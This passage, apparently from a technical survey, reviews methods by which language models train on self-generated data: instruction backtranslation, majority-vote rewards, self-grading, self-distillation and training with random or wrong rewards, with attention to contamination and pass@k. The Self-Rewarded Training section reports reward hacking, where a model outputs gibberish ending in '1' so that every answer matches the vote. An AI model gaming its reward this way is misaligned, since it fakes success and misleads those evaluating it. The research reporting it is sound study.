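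Instruction backtranslation, which Li and colleagues introduced, avoids model-written answers. The web already contains many texts that would be good answers to some question. The method finds such texts and has a model write the questions:

1. Developers fine-tune LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs with the order reversed, so that it predicts the instruction from the answer.
2. This model writes an instruction for each of 502,000 passages from web pages.
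3. A second model, trained on the same pairs in the normal order, rates each new pair out of 5. Developers keep the top-rated pairs and fine-tune LLaMA on them together with the human-written pairs.
4. The resulting model rates all the candidates again, and a final round of training uses its selection of about 42,000.

For a passage about Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the model wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." Other instructions fit their passages less well. For example, a request for advice on what to tell parents about a sports-coaching business's programmes was paired with the business's own description of them as the answer.

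A person who never saw the instruction wrote the target, while the student model supplies the instruction and the filter. A gain therefore isn't evidence that the model can learn from its own answers. The training prompt records part of the target's origin, with one tag for assistant-style answers and another for web text. The model beat text-davinci-003 on 66.5% of prompts with the tags and 60.0% without them, though each figure has a standard error of 3 points.

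Adding data improved performance steadily when the filter was used, but brought no improvement without it. A researcher had judged 20% of a set of 250 pairs to be good. Among the pairs the first model selected from this set, 44% were good, though that figure rests on only about ten pairs. The share was 52% for the second model and 88% for GPT-4. The filter more than doubled the share of good pairs, which was evidently enough to make it useful even though about half of what it accepted was poor.

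The final 65-billion-parameter model, Humpback, beat text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of prompts, again with GPT-4 as judge. The best comparable model trained without a stronger teacher did so on 71.8%. But one of the answers that Li and colleagues present as an improvement in mathematical reasoning is wrong. In the problem, a man jogs twice around a three-mile course, taking 20 minutes for the first lap and 25 for the second, so his average speed is 8 miles per hour. The model trained only on the human pairs answered 4, and the improved model answered 13.33.

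Li and colleagues also report a comparison that the Self-Instruct experiments lack. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, training raised LLaMA 65B's score from 54.8% to 59.0% when the prompt contained no examples. With five examples in the prompt, the untrained model scored 63.4% and the trained model scored lower. Most or all of the gain therefore seems to come from better use of knowledge already in LLaMA.

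### Questions generated from topic names

More recent systems also drop the seed tasks. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) describes several from 2025 and 2026, including Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Self-Questioning Language Models. In these systems, one role poses problems and another solves them, and program execution or a majority vote checks the answers.

Their own method, published in October 2026, starts from topic names such as "college_mathematics". For each topic, the model writes a question, a worked solution and an answer. Two filters follow:

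- **Pseudo-verification.** The model solves the question again without seeing its earlier solution, then solves a paraphrase of it. Both answers must match the original one.
- **The consensus gate.** The student answers the question several times. If every answer matches the generated one, the question is too easy and is left out.

The first filter removes ambiguous questions and careless slips, but a mistake that the model makes every time passes. Suppose that the model's answers to 100 questions divide like this, and that the two checks are independent:

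| Type of answer | Questions | Chance of repeating it in each check | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 90% | 48.6 |
| Careless slip | 25 | 20% | 1.0 |
| Firm misconception | 15 | 90% | 12.2 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 21%, but nearly all the remaining errors are misconceptions. Sick and colleagues acknowledge that the filter measures consistency instead of correctness, so consistent errors still enter training.

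In this method, the student answers the question without seeing the generated solution, and a copy of the student that does see it guides the student token by token, as in the self-distillation methods that developed from STaR. This limits the harm from incorrect solutions because the student isn't trained to reproduce them directly.

On MMLU, this raised the score of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, from 37.5% to 47.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same generated data reached 38.3%. The new method reached 42.7% without the filters, 45.4% with pseudo-verification, and 47.7% once the consensus gate was added. These scores may be slightly high, because the researchers compared settings on MMLU itself, and the settings they used scored best there.

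They also tested training on wrong answers. With the filters off, they replaced some of the generated answers with incorrect ones:

| Answers replaced | Fine-tuning on the answers | Answers shown only to the guiding copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% | 42.7% |
| 25% | 38.1% | 42.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% | 40.8% |

Wrong answers had done GPT-3 little harm because it had so much to learn about form. Gemma 4 E2B already followed instructions, and the test compared the probabilities of the answer options, so there was no format to learn. Fine-tuning on mostly wrong answers lowered its score below the starting point. The new method kept the score above the starting point, but the result (40.8%) was about the same as when the copy had no solution to look at (40.6%).

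Scoring by probability rules out a gain from better formatting, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about the subjects. Two results suggest that much of the gain came from knowledge the model already had. The untrained model scored 69.9% on MMLU when it could reason at length before answering, far above the trained model's 47.7% without such reasoning. Training on topics for everyday reasoning and school mathematics, with no MMLU topics, also produced half the gain. Sick and colleagues say that the method can only amplify existing knowledge.

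The results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, are better evidence that training improved what the model can do at its best. There the model did reason at length, and every answer was readable before and after training. Accuracy rose from 72.7% to 80.9%, and from 84.4% to 93.0% for the larger Gemma 4 E4B. In the researchers' reimplementation, R-Zero reached 80.3% and 90.2%. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model solves problems that were previously out of reach. That would take a pass@k comparison.

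Human choices still shape the data. Many topic names are a benchmark's category labels, and the prompt for multiple-choice questions specifies four options, as in MMLU. The choice of topics also affects skills that the training doesn't target. E2B's score on MATH-500, the harder mathematics set, rose from 56.5% to 64.1% after training on topics for MMLU and GSM8K, but fell to 51.6% when the researchers added topics for everyday reasoning.

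## Majority votes and self-grading: the model as its own judge

STaR checks answers against an answer key, and ReST scores translations with a reward model trained on human judgements. Majority voting and self-grading filter answers without outside evidence. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and the most common answer counts as correct. In self-grading, the model scores its own answers. Both methods allow training on questions that nobody has answered, but a gap in the model's knowledge affects the filter as well as the answers. Yang and colleagues warn that the risks of correlated errors and reward exploitation grow as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

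### Voting on one question

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability p. A majority of three samples is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

V(p) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over three independent samples is right 64.8% of the time (0.216 + 0.432). If the model is right 40% of the time, the vote is right 35.2% of the time. With 101 samples, the gap widens to about 98% for the first model and 2% for the second.

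If training makes the model's answers match the votes exactly, V(p) becomes the next round's p. Over four rounds, accuracy that starts at 60% rises to 64.8%, 71.6%, 80.3% and 89.9%, while accuracy that starts at 40% falls to 35.2%, 28.4%, 19.7% and 10.1%. Training on the vote therefore reinforces whichever answer is already most common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

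In a set with equal numbers of 60% and 40% questions, the losses would cancel the gains. Voting works better on open-ended mathematics, where wrong answers tend to scatter and the right one can lead with 30% of the votes. But errors can also concentrate on one answer. In the pencil problem, the right answer, 39, and the wrong answer, 37, each have a probability of 0.40, so the vote could settle on either, and training would then reinforce it. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wu, Tan and colleagues argue that on complex reasoning tasks the correct solutions are often in the minority.

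### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested how much a model can improve when majority votes among its own answers are the only training signal. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), is ordinary reinforcement learning without an answer key. The model writes 32 solutions to each question. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't. SRT recomputes the majority answer at every step, so the labels change as the model does.

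In the main experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, separately on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from a harder collection called DAPO. For comparison, other runs used the true answers. The researchers tested on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, another American competition, and kept all three out of training.

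At its best, SRT roughly doubled the base model's accuracy, whichever set it trained on. On the MATH and AIME problems, it matched the best result from training with true labels. On DAPO, it improved as quickly as training with true labels at first, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final accuracy of the run with true labels. Its accuracy then fell, while the run with true labels kept improving.

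The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the reward that the model gave itself. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded to every prompt with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. This is reward hacking: when every answer is 1, every answer matches the majority and earns the maximum reward. More of the same training can't fix this, because when all 32 solutions earn the same reward, none is better than average and the update is zero.

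In the two-answer example, reinforcing the leading answer to each question would leave the model about as accurate as its original votes, so the example doesn't account for a result this bad. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* uses its proposition to explain the collapse in its own experiments, but the proposition covers only this milder effect. The rest of the damage must come from using one set of weights for every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, giving the same answer everywhere is easier to learn than solving the task.

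Collapse can also leave the reasoning intact. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. After 846 steps, it correctly worked out that a sucrose solution needs 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in Qwen2.5-3B and two other Qwen models trained on MATH. Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse on that dataset only after more than two passes through the data. The failure is evidently not limited to one model or dataset, though all these models belong to the Qwen family.

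### Keeping the vote from collapsing

The simplest remedy Shafayat and colleagues tried was early stopping. They held out 1% of DAPO with its true answers and stopped training when accuracy on it peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same step, so a small held-out set is enough to decide when to stop. This method does require true answers, but only for about 170 problems.

They also took all the votes from the base model before training and never updated them, so the model could no longer earn rewards by changing what counted as correct. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good as SRT's. Voting again at every step therefore seems to have added risk without much benefit.

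The last remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO. The researchers chose these problems either by how often the model solved them, which requires labels, or by the size of the winning vote, which doesn't. With both methods, the model got through three passes without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained with true labels on all of DAPO. Its self-assigned reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. The researchers suspect this is why it didn't collapse, and expect that it still could with longer training.

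Other remedies change the vote itself. *Co-rewarding* adds rephrased versions of the questions and reports stable voting accuracy on both the original and the rephrased questions. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole distribution of answers instead of only the most common one, and penalises overconfident samples and low agreement. Neither method can detect an error that the model makes consistently.

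### Why wrong votes do little harm at first

It is still surprising that SRT ever matched true labels, since many of its votes must have been wrong. To look for an explanation, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, used the same samples to compute the weight update that votes would produce and the one that true labels would produce. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction on five Qwen and Llama models.

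A wrong majority vote has little effect on the model's output for that question. At practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in the output on a question came from training on that question, and the rest came from other questions in the batch. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimate that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

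Wrong labels cancel out if they are unrelated to each other. Let r be the true reward, 1 or 0, and suppose that each reward flips with probability ε. The expected reward is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r

Training compares each solution with the average for its question, which removes the constant ε. The expected update is therefore the correct one multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped at random, the update should point the same way but be 40% as long, which matched the measurements. When Wilson and colleagues instead flipped the same share by length, choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the update no longer pointed in the right direction.

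This fits both halves of the SRT experiment. Early mistakes vary from question to question and average out, but always answering "1" is the same mistake on every question, so it doesn't average out however large the batch is.

The comparison omits questions on which the samples were all right or all wrong (92 of the 256 in one batch), so the close agreement applies only to questions that the model sometimes but not always gets right. When every sample is wrong, true labels produce no update, but a vote can still push the model towards its most common mistake. Despite the close agreement, the model trained with true labels ended with higher majority-vote accuracy on held-out questions.

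### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo and colleagues (2025) applied the same reward to the test questions, without their answers, and called this test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Shafayat and colleagues describe it as equivalent to SRT used at test time. In their version, they found modest gains over a majority vote among the base model's answers, and no collapse. They suspect that because AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, the model settles on an answer to each so quickly that training runs out of signal before it can find one answer to give to every question.

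According to *SeRL* (2025), the benefit of vote training is that a model reaches with a single answer the accuracy that previously took a vote. Wilson and colleagues cite a TTRL result that goes further. With 64 votes per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2%, and its average accuracy with one answer also ended above the original 66.4%. This couldn't happen if each question only reinforced its own leading answer, so training on some questions must have improved answers to others. Some of what transferred may not have been mathematical skill, however, since a base model can lose marks by presenting its answers badly, and even random rewards raise some models' scores.

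Wilson and colleagues count TTRL among the methods that often recover most of the gain from true labels, but that gain can be small. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation*, ran TTRL and GRPO on 29,400 training problems with identical settings, except that TTRL's rewards came from votes and GRPO's came from true answers. Across three years of AIME problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 21.4% before training, 22.4% after TTRL and 23.1% after GRPO. Two smaller models also gained less than three points from either method.

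### Self-distillation without an answer key

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guiding copy of on-policy self-distillation but gives it one of the model's own solutions instead of a reference solution. The model solves each problem eight times. If at least half the solutions share an answer, the longest of those becomes the reference, and training corrects the solutions that reached a different answer. Questions without a clear majority, or on which all eight solutions agree, contribute nothing to training.

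In a sample of 64 training problems, 94.0% produced a clear enough vote, and 86.7% of the winning answers were correct. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with Qwen3's "thinking" mode off or on.

| Training | 4B, thinking off | 8B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 43.6 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| GRPO with true answers | 45.9 | 45.4 | 76.4 | 76.9 |
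| Self-distillation with reference solutions | 46.3 | 52.0 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| TTRL | 41.8 | 43.5 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Self-distillation with voted solutions | 49.5 | 54.3 | 77.1 | 78.0 |

Li and colleagues claim that their method matches or beats training with the true answers. "Matches" is the safer claim, because they reported each method's best checkpoint on the test sets and had not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. The 8B model scored 54.3 in the main comparison and 57.1 in a test of settings, apparently with the same configuration. That difference is larger than the method's lead over self-distillation with reference solutions. The biggest gains also came with thinking off, and even then the trained model scored far below the untrained model with thinking on.

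The gain may have little to do with whether the vote is right. Accuracy fell from 58.6 when 30% of the solutions had to agree to 44.4 when 90% did, though the stricter rule also leaves fewer disagreements to learn from. When the guiding copy was given only the voted answer instead of a whole solution, the student scored lower than the untrained model. Ichihara and colleagues had found that a worked solution to an unrelated problem could guide the student better than a solution to the same problem. A test with unrelated solutions would show whether the vote matters.

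Chen and colleagues propose combining information from two sampled solutions to the same problem instead of picking a winner. A frozen copy of the model is given the student's partial solution along with each of the two sampled solutions in turn. Each sampled solution raises or lowers the probabilities of possible next tokens, relative to their probabilities when the copy is given a solution to an unrelated problem instead. If both solutions change a token's probability in the same direction, the smaller change enters the training target, and if they change it in opposite directions, neither change does. A solution with a wrong final answer can therefore still contribute a useful step.

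This raised Qwen3-8B's AIME average from 21.4% to 54.4%, far above GRPO with true answers. But thinking was again switched off, and the trained model's 59.7% on AIME 2024 is below the 75.6% that Li and colleagues measured for the untrained model with thinking on. The method also discounts the contribution of unrelated solutions, which is hard to reconcile with Ichihara and colleagues' finding that such solutions help so much.

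### Models that grade their own answers

A vote needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for an essay or a piece of advice. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024), the model grades such answers itself. It writes several answers to each new prompt, then scores each one out of 5 using a rubric in a grading prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO, the preference-training method that SPIN resembles. The trained model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

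Yuan and colleagues reported that the model's answers and its grading both improved over three rounds. But the evidence for better answers came largely from using GPT-4 as a judge. The answers also grew longer each round, and such judges tend to favor longer answers. The model's grading also depended partly on human judgment, because before the first round the model had trained on human-written answers and on examples of grading derived from human rankings.

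Some evidence suggests that models can grade answers before anyone teaches them to. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. With a few examples in the prompt, its predictions were much better than chance. However, a model can predict scores fairly well by guessing near the judge's average, so the researchers used a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily to discourage this. For self-training, a model needs the more specific ability to tell which of two answers to the same question is better.

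Further training on only 160 different examples improved the model's predictions on all three open-ended benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as bringing out an ability the model already had. But its training scores came from GPT-5.4, so the improved grader is partly distilled from a stronger judge.

In the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022), a model revises its own answers to produce training targets. The researchers gave the model prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, then had it criticise each answer against a written principle and rewrite it. The model could repeat this several times with different principles. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the original prompts paired with the rewritten answers. Because the training prompts omit the principle and the criticism, the fine-tuned model learns to give the revised answer directly.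 This is self-distillation, with targets the model produced under better conditions, but the method doesn't check whether a revision improved the answer.

None of these methods does without human-made material:

| Method | What decides which answers to favour | Human-made material |
|---|---|---|
| SRT and TTRL | Agreement on the final answer | Questions, and labels if used for early stopping |
| Self-distillation with voted solutions | Agreement on the final answer | Questions, and a model already trained to reason |
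| Self-rewarding models | The model's own scores | Example answers, human rankings and a grading rubric |
| Constitutional AI, supervised stage | The model's revisions, without a later check | Principles, example revisions, some of the prompts, and earlier human feedback on helpfulness |

### When theory predicts a gain

*Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2024) explains self-improvement by the difference between how well a model generates answers and how well it verifies them. Training on answers the model selects can help if they are right more often than answers drawn at random. It has no benefit if they are right equally often, and does harm if they are right less often.

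For three votes on a two-answer question, this generation-verification gap is

V(p) − p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The gain is negative when p is below one half, and zero at 0, one half and 1. It is largest, at 9.6 percentage points, when the model is right about 79% of the time. Majority voting therefore helps most with questions that a model usually gets right but not reliably. Other kinds of verification can have a gap even where the model usually fails, as with sudoku, where checking a completed grid is much easier than solving the puzzle. For factual recall, Song and colleagues found little or no gap, presumably because recognising the right fact takes the same knowledge as stating it.

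*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Audrey Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes self-improvement as sharpening. In the basic version, the model scores a text by the probability it gives that text. Training adds no new information but moves probability towards the highest-scoring text, so the model produces in one attempt what it could otherwise find only by comparing many samples. Sharpening improves accuracy if the model's most probable text is right more often than a random sample, and it does nothing if the model already produces that text every time.

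The model must also be able to find the text, and as with ReST-EM, finding a rare solution takes many samples. Huang and colleagues show that methods that rely on a fixed base model's samples can't avoid this. Reinforcement learning can sometimes reduce the number of samples needed, because the model changes as it explores.

In the pencil problem, the result depends on what the model scores. The model's most probable solution multiplies 12 by 4 to get 46 and ends in 37. The answer 39 is as probable overall as 37, but its probability is split between two solutions. Three-sample voting would be equally likely to pick 37 or 39, while sharpening by probability would teach the model to answer 37 every time.

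## Training with random or wrong rewards: gains the filter did not cause

A model can improve by training on majority votes even when many of the votes are wrong, which raises the question of how much of the improvement depends on the filter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its own solutions with less and less accurate rewards, ending with rewards decided by a coin toss. The coin-toss rewards produced most of the gain that rewards based on the true answers did.

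### Five rewards, ten models

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The method was GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several solutions to the same question. Only the rule for earning a reward of 1 changed between runs:

| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 27.1 |
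| Wrong | A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the box that the prompt asked for | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues created the wrong reward by keeping only the training questions on which the majority vote was wrong and rewarding solutions that matched that vote.

The pattern was similar on AIME 2024, where true rewards raised the score by 15.3 points and wrong and random rewards each raised it by 10.2. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, true rewards had a clear advantage. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, on a test where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points.

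Nine other models went through the same training. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only with true rewards. Llama models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse. Shao and colleagues also reran test-time reinforcement learning and again found strong gains on Qwen models and often none on other models.

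### Solutions written as code

To explain the difference, Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had and that training could make more common. Before training, 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers contained Python code, although it had no way to run code. It wrote a program and then wrote what the program would print. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without code 28.0%. (One table in the paper has 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

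Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the accuracy gain came from questions on which the model switched from words to code. True rewards also made code more common at first, but its use fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

If code is the cause, asking for it should help without any training. Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python":

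| Model | Usual prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

This is good evidence that code matters for the two mathematical models, but it can't be the whole explanation. If every answer used code and such answers stayed 60.9% accurate, the 7B model would gain 11.5 points, about half its gain from random rewards. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing code, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well on MATH-500 as before.

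Wrong answers can be useful training targets. Many are close to the right value, so the solutions that reach them may be mostly sound. A solution must also finish and state a readable answer to match the target, so the reward is partly for format.

### How a coin toss could favour anything

The gains from random rewards need a different explanation. GRPO computes each solution's advantage A by subtracting the group's average reward from that solution's reward, then reinforces solutions with positive A and suppresses those with negative A. If a coin toss decides the rewards, every solution's advantage is zero on average, and when most of the rewarded solutions are right, so are most of the suppressed ones. The gains therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded solutions being right.

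Shao and colleagues find a possible source of bias in the clipping term, which stops the model from changing too much on one batch of samples. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the sample. For each token, GRPO raises

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function keeps ρ between the two limits and ε is 0.2. With random rewards, there are three cases:

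- Between the limits, upward and downward pushes cancel on average.
- If ρ rises above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes but not the downward ones, so the average push is down.
- If ρ falls below 0.8, clipping removes the downward pushes, so the average push is up.

A token that starts at a probability of 0.50 has limits at 0.40 and 0.60, so clipping limits its movement in both directions. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits at 0.68 and 1.02, but a probability cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only push it up. Over many batches, whatever the model already favours would become more likely, including code. The February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues makes this the central explanation, whereas the first version left the exact mechanism to future work.

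The experimental support is shaky. In the original study, runs without clipping varied a lot and did not improve on average. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model with the same main settings and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes.

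That calculation does not rule out the clipping account, because the random, unclipped part averages out over many updates while a steady bias adds up. If a bias a seventeenth the size of the noise always pointed the same way, its accumulated effect would match that of the noise after about 17², or 289, updates, and these runs lasted for hundreds. The conflicting runs are a bigger problem for the clipping account, because they suggest that results with random rewards depend so much on chance that a few runs can support either conclusion.

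Chen and colleagues propose that whether a model benefits from random rewards depends on how strong it is. If n of G solutions are right, true rewards give the right ones a total advantage of n(1 − n/G), before rescaling. Random rewards lose n(G − n)/G of this on average, and this loss shrinks as n rises above half of G. But the two expressions are equal, so random rewards remove the entire push towards right answers on average, however strong the model is. The formula can explain why training disrupts strong models less, but not why they improve.

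Their experiments are more useful. A Llama model that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before unclipped training made it collapse. A clipped run also improved. Gains from random rewards are therefore not unique to Qwen. (Chen and colleagues say that this model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination, so it doesn't rule out memorised answers. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have let a long-winded model gain by finishing sooner.)

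### Test questions the model had seen

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data contained the test questions. They gave models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
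| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the related model Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions but only 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. These results are hard to explain without contamination.

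To see what rewards do without it, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and operations. They trained on 700 problems of a given length and tested on 300 others. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never pay out. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, they used

reward = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

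with a tiny constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. True rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards made training unstable, with at most small gains on problems of five steps that faded at ten steps. Rewarding the opposite of the true signal made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards help Qwen to retrieve memorised answers. They accept the clipping argument but apply it to the tokens of those answers, which already have high probability. The arithmetic test doesn't quite establish this. It removes contamination, but a long calculation also leaves little scope for choosing a better method, so random rewards might fail there even if they had helped elsewhere by making a good method more common. AIME 2025 is a fairer comparison, and gains from spurious rewards were small there too.

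There is also evidence that the model wasn't simply recalling answers. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which stored answers can't explain. When they retold the questions as different stories, the model stopped using code. It may have memorised how to solve familiar types of question as well as some of the answers.

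### A starting score that was too low

Part of the gain may not have been an improvement in mathematics. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Graphcore's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives the paper's starting score as 49.4% and the comparison score as 64.3%. Measured from the higher score, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from true rewards from 29.1 to 14.2. These figures are rough because the two starting scores come from different prompts.

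Wu and colleagues similarly found that the official chat template, the fixed wording that surrounds each question, substantially lowered the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original researchers, reports that a prompt of meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points with no training. Almost any change to this model's prompt or weights seems able to recover accuracy lost to the default prompt.

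### Which explanation has the better evidence

*Checking the Checkers* (October 2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, still called the cause of gains from random or wrong rewards an open question. It lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

Contamination has the best direct evidence of the three explanations, and it explains why the gains look so much larger on old benchmarks than on new ones. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that spurious rewards activate stored answers in Qwen, and looks for the layers involved. But the presence of contamination doesn't prove that it caused the gains, and the results with Python and placeholder prompts suggest that much of the improvement came from changing how the model responds.

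A newer experiment supports that broader explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the instruction "Solve the math problem" appeared above the questions, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 steps. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had whatever produced the gain. The result also shows that OLMo models can respond to random rewards at some stages of their training, although those in the original study did not.

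### Does training add abilities or make them more reliable?

If random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has, true rewards might mostly do the same. Yue and colleagues argue that they do, since base models overtook trained ones at large k in the comparison described earlier. In one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

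For example, suppose training raises the model's chance of solving problem A from 40% to 90% and lowers its chance of solving problem B from 2% to 0.1%.

| Samples per problem (k) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 45.1% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 58.8% | 50.5% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 54.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 81.6% |

Pass@1 more than doubles because of problem A, but the curves cross at five samples because of problem B. With eight samples per question, only 15% of batches (1 − 0.98⁸) contain a correct solution to B. In the other 85%, B contributes nothing to training, while updates from A change the weights that both problems share.

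The model still has some chance of solving B, so with enough samples the two curves would meet again. A crossover therefore shows that solutions have become rarer, not that the model has lost an ability. Raising pass@1 from 2% to 90% would also be very valuable, even if it added no ability in this sense.

Yue and colleagues give other evidence that the base model sets the limit. On AIME 2024, nearly all the problems that the trained model solved were ones that the base model could also solve. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives a text high probability:

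perplexity = exp( − average of log p(token | everything before it) )

The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions was about as low as on the more likely of its own solutions, so the base model could plausibly have written the trained model's solutions itself. However, this test covered only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

The crossover also does not seem to come from the problems with Qwen and MATH-500, because it appears with Llama-3.1-8B and on programming tasks, where unit tests make lucky guesses unlikely. It was large on Minerva, whose truncated questions the smaller Qwen models could hardly ever complete. The trained model's less varied output explains some of the crossover. When Yue and colleagues raised that model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

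### Replies to the pass@k result

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) distinguishes correct reasoning from correct answers. A reward that checks only the answer can still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. In the pencil problem, sound solutions are always right and unsound ones are right a seventh of the time. Subtracting the overall average of 40% gives sound solutions an average advantage of 0.60 and unsound ones −0.26, before rescaling. The resulting improvement in reasoning may not show up in pass@k at large k, which also counts right answers reached by unsound reasoning.

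However, luck doesn't seem to explain the whole crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes on AIME 2024 and found that the base model had produced at least one correct solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. Six problems are too few to show which model reasons better.

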